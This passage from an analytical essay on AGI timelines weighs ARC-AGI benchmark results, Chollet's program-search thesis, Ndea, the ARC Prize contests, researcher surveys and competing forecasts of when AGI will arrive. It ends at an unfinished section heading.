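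Two software companies have published scores far above the official ones. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* lists 96.15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from a "cold" start, compared with the 13.3 percent that OpenAI obtained with the official harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.16 percent. If these results hold up on games that the developers had never seen, the summer's sudden rise was partly a delay in measurement.

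These results call for caution because both companies sell or promote the software they were testing, and developers can adjust a harness to suit games that anyone can play. The foundation's paper on version 3 warns that people can raise scores by building their own understanding of the games into the harness, without improving the model at anything else. ARC Prize (2026) also reports that, according to the developer of a prize-winning open entry, results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. The developer had turned off all the extra machinery for that entry's best run.

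It isn't clear which games are harder. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, whereas Agno says the private ones are harder. Sol did better on the public games, the opposite of what ARC Prize's claim would suggest. ARC Prize's policy is also to test each model only once, so a difference of a few points may be luck. Companies must agree not to keep the puzzles, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak over time.

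The harness can't explain the whole difference between Sol's and Astra's scores. With saved reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games and Astra scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private ones. Unless the two sets differ enormously in difficulty, Astra was a much better player under similar conditions.

### Why a general index hardly noticed

If a general ability to learn had suddenly arrived, it should have shown up in more than one test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. That is about 16 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14 or 15. Over roughly the same period, the record on ARC-AGI version 2 rose from below 10 percent to 95 percent.

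A second index also shows Astra among its peers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Astra 53 points, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released within a month of it, and one more than OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol. The report also shows that steady progress across companies can look like a jump to someone who follows only one line of models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points more than the model Google had released about seven months earlier, its most recent outside the smaller Flash class, but this gain only brought Google level with the leader.

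The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Each benchmark has a range of difficulty over which scores rise quickly, and ARC-AGI's range is narrow because its puzzles all test much the same thing. An index that mixes easy and hard tests covers a much wider range, so it rises more smoothly. Scores on version 3 can therefore rise steeply in one summer while models improve at their usual speed overall.

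A smooth index is only weak evidence that nothing new has happened, though. Most benchmarks reward knowledge and practised skills, so a model that had become much better at learning unfamiliar rules might gain little on medical or programming tests it could already do from memory. If the program-search thesis is right, the largest benefits should appear in work without a standard test, such as starting a new line of research, and they might take a year or more to show. The indexes are evidence against the idea that poor learning from few examples was holding back all the other abilities that benchmarks measure, because the other scores didn't rise faster after models overcame most of that weakness on ARC-AGI.

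### What small, cheap systems can do

High scores on ARC-AGI don't necessarily require a general system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76 percent of version 1's public puzzles, with two attempts at each. o3's cheaper result was about the same, though on a different set of puzzles. Training the model from scratch and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on a single H100 chip.

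The model was trained only on these puzzles. Its vocabulary is ten colours and four markers for the layout of the grids. Each square comes with its coordinates, which preserve the two-dimensional layout when the model processes the grid as a sequence. The researchers enlarged the training data by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and scaling the grids, and trained the model to predict four squares ahead instead of one, which raised its score from about 70 to 76 percent. They also trained it on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the answers.

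On version 2, the same approach solved about 17 percent of the puzzles, or 22 percent when eight models worked together. The fall from 76 to 17 percent is steeper than the two- or threefold drop that Vahdati and colleagues found for most methods. Much of what the model had learned seems to have been specific to version 1.

The project had begun as an attempt at guided search. Cognizant wanted to train a network to score candidate grids so that an evolutionary search could find the right one. This didn't work as well as hoped, but testing it required a second model to propose candidates, and that model turned out to solve most of the puzzles itself. This result is mildly discouraging for someone who expects explicit search to be the missing piece. It doesn't show that guided search fails in general, because the search was over finished grids and not over the programs that produce them.

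AlexNot, the symbolic system from the first section, does search for programs. It solved 13.33 percent of version 2's public puzzles without a neural network, at $0.000035 a puzzle. The third-placed team in the 2025 contest scored 12.64 percent on the private puzzles with much more computation. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent at $13.62 a puzzle, about 390,000 times AlexNot's cost.

The low cost is less encouraging because extra computation is unlikely to raise the score in proportion. It only extends the search to slightly longer programs. AlexNot also starts with hand-written routines that recognise patterns such as the objects and shapes in a grid, and somebody would have to write new ones for a different field. But Case and Danger report a version that recovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a small amount of noisy data, so the basic method isn't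 limited to coloured grids.

The best result came from combining neural and symbolic approaches. The winning entry of the 2025 contest, a purely neural system, had scored 24 percent. When Case and Danger added AlexNot to it, the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. This suggests that AlexNot's symbolic search was solving some puzzles that the network couldn't, as one would expect from Chollet's plan to combine intuition with search. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and their result doesn't support doing so.

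Other tiny systems also show that good performance on version 1 is possible without anything close to general intelligence. Vahdati and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters that scored 45 percent by repeatedly revising its answer, and another with only 76,000 that scored between 20 and 34 percent by looking for the most compact description of each puzzle. None of these systems can hold a conversation or write a business letter. According to Case and Danger, the benchmark was meant only to detect a minimum level of ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

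### What Astra's notes mean for the thesis

How Astra played is more informative than its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reviewed 160 recorded games together with the models' reasoning. In one common failure, which it called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model saw correctly what an action had just done but built a wrong theory of the game around it. Models also dropped correct theories or held on to wrong ones.

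By September, ARC Prize was describing a model that played very differently. Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in the shorthand notes mentioned in the first section, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the model "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page. OpenAI chose which comments to publish there, but the foundation's detailed account supports Kamradt's.

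One interpretation is that the thesis was right about what intelligence needs, and language models have acquired it. A set of logical rules that predicts what a game will do next is in effect a short program, and Astra found such rules from a small amount of play. Case and Danger list Gary Marcus among the long-standing advocates of combining neural networks with explicit symbols. Astra's notes resemble that combination, except that the symbols are text the network writes. The foundation doesn't let models run code during its tests by default, so in the scored games Astra apparently had to follow its own rules by reasoning alone.

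Researchers had been combining language models with program search for some time. One paper that received an award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition used self-improving language models to evolve programs. Vahdati and colleagues identify a loop of proposing, checking and revising as the common feature of that year's best systems. It remains uncertain how much Astra searches. Its notes contain the rules it settled on, and a player who guesses the right rule at once doesn't need to search. But this matters less than it might seem, because the thesis requires a guide good enough to make search almost unnecessary.

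A stronger interpretation is that Astra refutes the strong form, since it belongs to the present line of language models and learned these games from about as little experience as a person does. A defender of the strong form could answer that the new training methods and memory tools make Astra more than a language model. But if every improvement that works counts as a new method, no result could refute the strong form, and it no longer gives a reason to expect AGI later than the trend implies.

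The defender's better reply is that Chollet's definition corrects for prior knowledge, whereas the score on version 3 counts only the player's actions. A person draws on life experience in a new game, while Astra draws on a vast amount of training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that training resembled these games. Practice on similar tasks can help a lot. The winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 percent on version 2, and Vahdati and colleagues conclude from this that the systems' reasoning is still tied to what they know. A company could produce practice games in the same way, and a high score alone wouldn't show whether it had.

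The remaining possibility is that the ability is real but narrow. In these games the rules never change, the screen is a small grid, and the game signals when a level is complete. A model can test a theory in seconds at no risk. Few of these conditions hold for someone managing a company or investigating a disease, where evidence arrives slowly and is unreliable, and it may be unclear what would count as success. Writing compact rules is a good strategy in these games because they run on compact rules, but it may be much less useful elsewhere.

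Claude Opus 4.6's results give this view some support. At the start of 2026, it scored 93 percent on version 1 and 68.8 percent on version 2, which seemed to show that it could infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples. Weeks later it scored 0.50 percent on version 3. Much of the drop may have been due to the harness and the scoring, but the model had clearly not acquired a skill that carried over to exploring a game by itself. Astra's results could likewise be specific to the kind of problem in version 3.

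The evidence currently best supports a combination of absorption and narrowness. Language models can now find short symbolic explanations for unfamiliar situations, at least where the rules are fixed and they can check their guesses. This makes the strong form considerably less plausible than it was when Chollet spoke to Patel in 2024, but doesn't refute it, because the strong form concerns search that works in every domain.

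A new version of the benchmark would be a fairer test than further gains on this one, if the foundation ran it on models that already existed when it came out. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which would remove the definite goals that make the current games easy to check. If Astra started near zero, as Opus 4.6 did on version 3, the narrow interpretation would look right, and the companies would probably need another round of development aimed at the new task. If Astra scored 40 or 50 percent on its first attempt, with the same harness as every other model, it would be hard to keep arguing that language models need a separate method for learning new things.

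## The research bets: Ndea and the ARC Prize

People who believe the strong form could respond to the benchmark record by building the method they say is missing, and Chollet has helped start two attempts. Ndea, the company he started with Knoop, works mostly in private. The ARC Prize contests pay anyone who makes progress on the puzzles and publishes the code. These two cases give some idea of what people are trying and how much effort goes into it, but they are too few to show how often such bets succeed.

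### A company of 15

Chollet left Google after about ten years and announced Ndea in January 2025. According to McKay's *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*, Knoop stepped back from daily work at Zapier, the software company he had co-founded, and the two planned a team of program-synthesis researchers working from around the world. Y Combinator lists Ndea in its Winter 2026 group of start-ups, with a founding year of 2024 and a team of 15.

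Ndea has raised $43.5 million in seed funding, the earliest stage of investment, according to the job site Standout, which gives no source. If that figure is right and each of the 15 people costs $1 million a year, including computing, the money would last about three years. If the search takes decades, the company would need to raise money many more times.

The Decoder reported at the launch that the founders considered program synthesis as important as deep learning, whereas most laboratories treated it as one small component. They also thought program synthesis was where deep learning had been in 2012. That comparison is generous, because in 2012 AlexNet beat every rival in its field's best-known contest, and program synthesis had no comparable win by 2025. Even if the comparison is right, the same pace would lead to a widely used product in about 2035, since ten years passed between AlexNet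 and ChatGPT.

By March 2026 Chollet was putting more emphasis on the symbolic half of the plan. Y Combinator's chapter list for its interview with him includes "Replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs". According to Summify's summary, he wants to rebuild machine learning on a new foundation rather than add another layer to language models. Summify also compares Ndea's principles to systems in which deep learning guides a search, so Ndea may still use neural networks to guide its search.

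### Symbolic descent

Chollet calls the new learning method "symbolic descent", after gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each number, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the network's error. It then moves each number a little in the better direction and repeats. This works because a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the error, so there is usually a direction that reduces it.

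Ndea wants to replace both the formula and the procedure. Its system would use a search called symbolic descent to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, instead of fitting a curve to them. Chollet hopes the resulting models will need much less training data, run more efficiently and generalize better. Ndea has not made public how a single step of the search works.

The preference for short models comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model M of some data D is the one with the lowest value of

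L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the length of the model in bits, and L(D | M) is the number of extra bits needed to reconstruct the data from the model. Suppose the data is 1,000 binary digits that repeat the pattern 011, with three exceptions. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits. A program that repeats the pattern might take 50 bits, and locating each exception takes about 10 more, for a total of about 80. A longer program that also predicted the exceptions would reduce the total only if it added fewer than 30 bits.

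The same example shows why the search is hard. A program that repeats 0110 instead of 011 is one small edit away from the right answer, but it gets half the digits wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its score gives no sign that it is close. Symbolic descent needs some substitute for the slope that gradient descent follows.

Two of Ndea's researchers have worked on methods that might help. In an episode of the company's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, Céline Hocquette discusses a method she published with Andrew Cropper in 2024. It breaks each example into small facts and learns short, reusable rules from them instead of one long program. If it could split a 10-step program built from 100 primitives into two independent 5-step rules, the number of candidates would fall from 10^20 to 2 × 10^10. The computer in the first section would check them all in under six hours instead of three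 million years.

Her colleague Clément Bonnet has worked on an approach that still uses gradient descent. The system in Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) guesses a program, runs it on a neural network that acts as the computer, and improves the guess by gradient descent until it fits the examples. They report better results than test-time training on tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways. This work may have little to do with Ndea's main method, which is supposed to work without gradients.

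CompressARC, the 76,000-parameter network by Isaac Liao and colleagues described in the previous section, looks for the most compact description of each puzzle. ARC Prize puts its score on version 2 at only about 4 percent, so knowing that the shortest description is the goal evidently doesn't make it easy to find.

Ndea does not appear to have released an algorithm, a benchmark score or a demonstration of symbolic descent. Most guests in the podcast episodes from December 2025 to February 2026 are outside researchers discussing their own papers. Cropper talks about Popper, a program that uses failed candidates to rule out others. If this removed half the options at each of 10 steps, the search would shrink about a thousandfold. Mark Santolucito discusses a method that removes unhelpful parts of the programming language before the search begins, which improved running time by about 50 percent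 on standard test problems. When each extra step makes a search a hundred times longer, doubling its speed lets it go only about a seventh of a step further in the same time.

### What the 10 to 15 percent could mean

Chollet's reported estimate of Ndea's chances comes only from the machine-written summary, which mentions a "lower perceived chance of immediate success (around 10-15%)". Y Combinator's description of the episode contains no such figure, so the estimate is unconfirmed. The summary also misspells the company's name as "NDIA", which is a reason to doubt its accuracy. The estimate is hard to interpret as well, because the summary doesn't define "immediate" or "success".

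Success might mean only that symbolic descent works, for example by matching neural networks on some scientific problems with far less data. Or it might mean AI that learns at least as efficiently as people, which Chollet hoped for at the launch and which is the only result that would supply the missing idea.

If the estimate is real, refers to human-level learning and covers five years rather than the ten assumed in the second section, it amounts to 2.1 to 3.2 percent a year. Five to eight independent, equally promising efforts would then bring the hazard rate to the break-even 16 percent. If the estimate refers only to a working method, and half of all working methods lead to human-level learning, it would take 11 to 17 efforts to reach that rate.

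The efforts are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can find the idea in the next five years, because it depends on a concept that doesn't exist yet. If the idea can be found, each team has a 25 percent chance of finding it, which makes 12.5 percent overall. With eight such teams, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one will find it, compared with 66 percent if the teams were independent. However many teams there are, the five-year chance can't exceed 50 percent. That is about 13 percent a year, still below the break-even rate.

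It is also hard to say how many comparable efforts exist. In January 2026, Marcus's *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* reported that LeCun had joined what sounded like a neurosymbolic company, one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Marcus took this as a sign that Silicon Valley was desperate for alternatives to pure language models. One reader replied that such moves are better evidence about the failure of language models than about the alternatives. The company focuses on reasoning and world models, which are internal simulations of how things behave. A world model can be a program or an ordinary neural network, so a forecaster shouldn't count every such company as searching for programs.

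Ndea's lack of announced results is weak evidence against it. If a team has a 2.5 percent chance of success each year, it has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing in its first two years.

### What the ARC Prize rewards

Chollet and Knoop launched the first contest, with $1 million in prizes, in June 2024, on the day of their interview with Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*). The 2026 contests offer $2 million, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Of this, $850,000 is for the games of version 3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. The first entry to score 100 percent wins $700,000, which carries over if no entry does. The other $150,000 is guaranteed, with half going to the best final scores and half to leading entries that publish their code by one of two earlier deadlines.

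Entries have no internet access during the test, so they can't use GPT-6 Astra or any other commercial model. They must also run on the contest's hardware. The 2025 winner cost $0.20 a puzzle, or about $48 for the 240 hidden puzzles. To win money, a team must publish all its code and methods.

Neural networks have won both completed contests and led at the first 2026 deadline, even though these conditions should suit program search, which is meant to work with few examples and without a huge model.

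| Contest | Winner | Score | Method | Program search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | the ARChitects | 53.5% on version 1 | Model adjusted on each puzzle's examples | No |
| 2025 | NVARC | 24.0% on version 2 | Small model trained on artificial puzzles | No |
| 2026, first deadline | The Duck | Best open entry on version 3 | Language model that writes and runs code | Partly |

In 2024 a team called MindsAI scored slightly higher than the ARChitects but kept its method private and so gave up the prize. In 2025 it published its code and came third.

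Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, built NVARC, starting from a model with 4 billion parameters. It got the top score in a competition that drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Program search did better in the separate competition for papers, where a method that uses language models to evolve programs took second prize. ARC Prize paid $70,000 for the two best papers and $50,000 for the five best scores combined.

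The Duck, by Tufa Labs, comes closest to program search. It uses an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which turns the state of a game into Python variables, writes and runs code, makes a move and looks at the result. But it improvises one piece of code after another and does not work through alternatives systematically. Its developers told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools made it worse, and that their gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the board. The third-placed entry could search over candidate actions, but its developer turned this off, along with other components, for the best run.

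So the contests have mostly rewarded better use of language models and other neural networks, as the gradual branch predicts. They are still a limited test of the thesis, because nobody has built a guide that works in every domain, and training one might take far more computation than most of these teams have.

### Did OpenAI set AGI back?

In 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. He blamed the leading laboratories' new secrecy and the success of language models, which he said had drawn the field away from other approaches.

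The amount of diversion this would take depends on how hard the idea is to find. With a constant hazard rate h, the average wait is about 1/h years. If the idea is fairly easy to find, OpenAI would have had to halve the chance of discovery, for example from 20 percent a year to 10 percent, which lengthens the average wait from five years to ten. A slight loss of effort is enough for a very hard idea, since a fall from 1 percent to 0.95 percent adds about five years to an average wait of a hundred. In that case, the claim could be true and make almost no difference to a forecast for the next decade.

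Program synthesis can gain researchers even if its share of the field shrinks. If the field triples and that share halves, the number of people working on program synthesis rises by half. Interest in ARC-AGI has grown, with ARC Prize receiving 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 the year before. McKay reports that big laboratories have begun to explore program synthesis too. This evidence doesn't show how many people would have worked on program synthesis without ChatGPT, but it makes a severe shortage less likely.

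The end of open publication probably hurt research on language models more than research on program search. Many of the researchers on Ndea's podcast work at universities, and their papers are public. Keeping a language model's training method secret hurts their work mainly if the method would have helped them build a better guide for the search.

Language models have made some program search cheaper. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) observe that the models are inefficient and unreliable on problems that need a large search. They therefore use coding agents to turn a few records of a model's reasoning into reusable symbolic solvers. If a model costs 50 cents a puzzle and a solver costs almost nothing to run, spending $100 to build the solver pays off after 200 puzzles. A solver made this way will probably help most with problems similar to those it came from, so it is not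 yet the general guide that the thesis requires. Language models also save researchers time, as when Anthropic's Claude models helped Case and Danger with the code and research for AlexNot, their purely symbolic system.

According to Summify, Chollet still believed in 2026 that other approaches could produce comparable breakthroughs if they received the same resources. One of his examples was genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best candidates. Extra computing power barely extends an unguided search, so the funding would have to go to people who could find better ways to guide it.

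His claim may have been reasonable in June 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Since then, language models have become useful to the research they supposedly crowded out, and they may have acquired part of the missing ability. "Five to ten years" is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI. A forecaster shouldn't adjust h because of it.

### Open and secret discoveries

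A discovery made through the ARC Prize would spread quickly. Case and Danger were able to combine AlexNot with NVARC because the winning code was public, and the second- and third-placed entries at the first 2026 deadline both started from the foundation's template. The Decoder reports that the foundation also expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step prompting did. If an open entry contained the missing idea, the companies with the most chips could be using it within months. AI might still improve suddenly, but it would do so at several companies at about the same time.

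Secrecy makes it more likely that one group will gain a large lead. If Ndea found the idea and kept it private, rivals would have to discover it for themselves. But a company of 15 people would need more hardware to develop anything that depends on large-scale training, and a demonstration that persuaded investors would also alert competitors. The biggest lead would come from a secret discovery at a company that already has chips, engineers and a strong language model to combine with the new method.

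Openness also makes discovery more likely if AGI needs more than one idea. Suppose two ideas are missing, and each of ten groups has a 20 percent chance of finding each one within five years. If they all publish, there is an 80 percent chance that everyone will have both ideas. If they all keep their work secret, the chance that at least one group has both is only 34 percent. If only one idea is missing, the chance that somebody finds it is 89 percent either way, and secrecy affects only who can use it. Ndea's privacy therefore has the same drawback that Chollet saw in OpenAI's.

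The contest can't guarantee that the most important advances will be made public. A method that leads to AGI would be worth far more than $700,000, so a team that realised it had one would have good reason not to enter. MindsAI turned down a prize in 2024 to keep a much smaller advance private. Forecasters should therefore expect the contests to reveal gradual progress more reliably than a major breakthrough.

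Both bets are tiny compared with the money going into scaling. The largest technology companies are spending several hundred billion dollars in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. Ndea's reported funding and the 2026 prizes together come to less than $50 million, which is 0.01% of $500 billion.

More money would not necessarily produce the idea quickly. One percent of $500 billion would pay for about 115 companies the size of Ndea. If each had an independent 2 or 3 percent chance per year of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed within a year would be 90 percent or more. That figure is not believable, because so many teams would duplicate each other's work and few researchers have the right training. Money would matter more after a discovery. If a small system clearly beat language models at learning unfamiliar tasks, and other groups could reproduce the result, the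 large companies could put billions of dollars into it within months.

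## Surveys and stated forecasts: who holds the view, and what dates they give

Ndea and the ARC Prize are small efforts, but many AI researchers share their doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. Most of those in the best-known survey on the subject did. It is unclear how many of them think program search is the missing part. Chollet thinks it is, and he now expects AGI sooner than many people who do not share that view.

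### What 76 percent of researchers doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

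That headline doesn't quite match the question, which covered all current approaches, not just language models, and was only about scaling them up. A researcher who expected language models to reach AGI with the help of a new training method could still have answered "very unlikely".

The meaning of "current" has changed too. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and some respondents may have counted them as a current approach while others didn't. If AGI arrives in 2030 from a descendant of those models, after several more changes in training, many of the 76 percent could say they were right, even though AGI came from the existing laboratories at about the time the trends implied. Their answer therefore fits both the gradual and the late branch, and gives a forecaster little reason to choose a later date.

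AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About 67 percent of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. People outside the leading companies know less about unreleased models, but they also have a smaller financial stake in the answer.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered those on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning ones, the 76 percent would be about 200 people out of 260. Sampling error would then be only about 5 points either way, but sceptics may have been keener to answer. If they were twice as likely to do so, their true share would be 61 percent, and if they were three times as likely, it would still be just over half.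 Most of this community therefore probably doubted scaling alone in early 2025. It is harder to say how many still do, since the best models at that time scored about 3 percent on the second version of ARC-AGI.

### What the doubters think is missing

Two of AAAI's other questions are more relevant to program search. One asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques (those that use explicit rules and logical relationships) AI would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half, including 24.8 percent who said three quarters or more. Press reports said over 60 percent of researchers held this view, but only people who had chosen the reasoning questions were asked, so those who said at least half made up about a third of the whole sample.

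It is also unclear what "half symbolic" would mean. The best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* explains. Its symbolic share could be measured by lines of code, by computing time or by how much worse it would play without the tree, and each measure could give a different percentage.

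Symbolic AI does not have to search for programs either. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, has collected more than 25 million statements of common sense, such as that a daughter is a child. Unlike Chollet, who wants the machine to find the rules, a researcher who thinks AI needs a store like this wants people to supply them.

The other question was which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, and 44.7 percent chose "Reasoning involves a search process", a minority even among people interested enough to answer. The question is also about a definition, so someone could think that reasoning doesn't always involve search and still believe that AGI will need a very good search method.

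TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* reports that 73 percent of respondents thought making AI more accurate would require research on new neural network architectures. Someone can want both new architectures and symbolic methods, and 76.9 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. But a new architecture could also be entirely neural. The report itself listed other weaknesses, including long-term planning, continual learning and the memory of particular events. Byrnes, who expects a brain-like learning algorithm, would also have counted among the doubters.

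Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, wants to combine neural networks with structured reasoning. In the example she gives in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, a language model produces an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. Her employer, IBM, is also developing this kind of system. This check would help with errors, but checking an answer is much easier than finding a short program that explains something new.

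Support for such neurosymbolic systems is little evidence of support for program search, because the term covers so many methods. Marcus told Scientific American that it includes "a very large universe" of them. In one, a language model turns a question into Python code, the code is run, and the model puts the result into words. By that definition, any commercial model that writes code to solve a problem is already neurosymbolic.

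Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about them, such as whether one is behind another. She says a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, and hers needs a tenth of that. With 7,000 examples, it reaches 92 percent. This supports Chollet's claim that symbolic methods can reduce the amount of training data needed, at least on a narrow task where the researcher already knows what kind of reasoning the questions require.

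Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, holds a view closer to the thesis. He wants a "conductor" that oversees the neural and symbolic parts of a system, and says that one flexible enough to work in any domain "would be AGI for me". Such a conductor resembles the general guide that program search needs.

Other prominent researchers disagree. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2024, said that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects mainly to building in human knowledge, and in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* he praises methods that use a lot of computation for "search and learning". He might therefore accept a program search that learned its own primitives, but he would not accept one that relied on hand-written routines, as AlexNot does. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural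 networks learn.

None of these surveys included a question about whether general intelligence requires an efficient search for programs. The majority who doubt that scaling alone is enough can't all be counted as supporters of that view, because they include people who want new neural networks, robots, better memory or a model of the brain. Program search is probably a minority view among them, but nobody has measured how many hold it.

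### Chollet's changing dates

Before 2025, Chollet put AGI about ten years away. In August 2025 he said about five years, which moved his date from about 2034 to about 2030. In March 2026 he said 2030 or the early 2030s, which is nearly the same date.

His estimate of the time until AGI halved after o3. He had good reason to expect AGI sooner if language models had partly acquired an ability he had thought they lacked.

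When his foundation released the third version of ARC-AGI, he also said in an interview that he would take a fast rise in scores as a genuine step towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra's score of 62.7 percent came less than six months later.

Chollet then brought his forecast forward again. *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), in Portugal's Pixel Magazine, reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. Taken literally, that would halve the time remaining and move a forecast of early 2031 to about the end of 2028. But faster progress on puzzles and games needn't mean faster progress on everything else AGI requires, and Live Science reports that the foundation gave a similar warning.

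Chollet has shortened his forecast at least twice since 2024, but his older remarks still circulate without mention of the change. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted his 2024 claim that OpenAI had set AGI back, and described his belief that language models are a dead end as steadfast.

A date around 2030 is hard to get from the strong form alone. If AGI depended on one missing idea and followed as soon as somebody had it, an even chance of AGI within four years would require a 16 percent chance each year of finding the idea, and an even chance within six years would require 11 percent. Both figures would be higher if the idea took time to develop. By comparison, Davidson's method gave less than 2 percent a year.

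Chollet's own company, Ndea, cannot account for most of the probability either. If he gives AGI an even chance by the early 2030s, and the unconfirmed 10 to 15 percent is his estimate that Ndea will build it by then, Ndea accounts for at most 30 percent of that chance. The rest has to come from other groups. He may expect several of them to be close to the idea, or he may think the large laboratories could reach AGI step by step. The second seems more likely, given his reactions to o3 and Astra, and it would mean that his forecast now relies largely on the weak form.

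In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But he did not accept that Astra was AGI. He expected it to fail often on open-ended tasks and considered the robustness of its symbolic models the most important unknown. Marcus therefore took Astra as support for his ideas about what AI needs, while another advocate of explicit symbols took it as a reason for an earlier date. These reactions are compatible, because someone can correctly identify what AI is missing even if they are wrong about who will supply it.

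### The same letters, different events

Chollet's dates look early beside those of most expert panels, but the forecasts below are about different events.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | March 2026 | AI learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | 2030 or early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
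| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Same as above | 2050, if before 2100 |
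| AI Impacts, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

(The definition in Chollet's row is his foundation's.)

Chollet and Kokotajlo name roughly the same year but reason differently. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures, a forecasting group, rely heavily on trends. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year. Chollet used to say that such trends measured the wrong thing. Their agreement on a date shows that a forecast reveals little about whether its author accepts the thesis.

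Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions with very different requirements. The question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam. The system must also learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. This last requirement is the closest to Chollet's concerns because it is a modest test of learning efficiency. The other question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The four-year gap between the two dates may therefore reflect the difficulty of robotics as much as the difficulty of achieving intelligence.

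*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much stricter standard. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that such an AI exists. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay meeting this standard for years.

The institute's dates are also conditional. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a conditional date only three years earlier than the experts' date.

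Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap of nearly 20 years between Chollet's forecast and that of the institute's experts. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Its panel also answered in April and May 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI's third version was still about half a percent. Metaculus's figures are from late July, after scores had begun to rise but before Astra.

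### How much the wording matters

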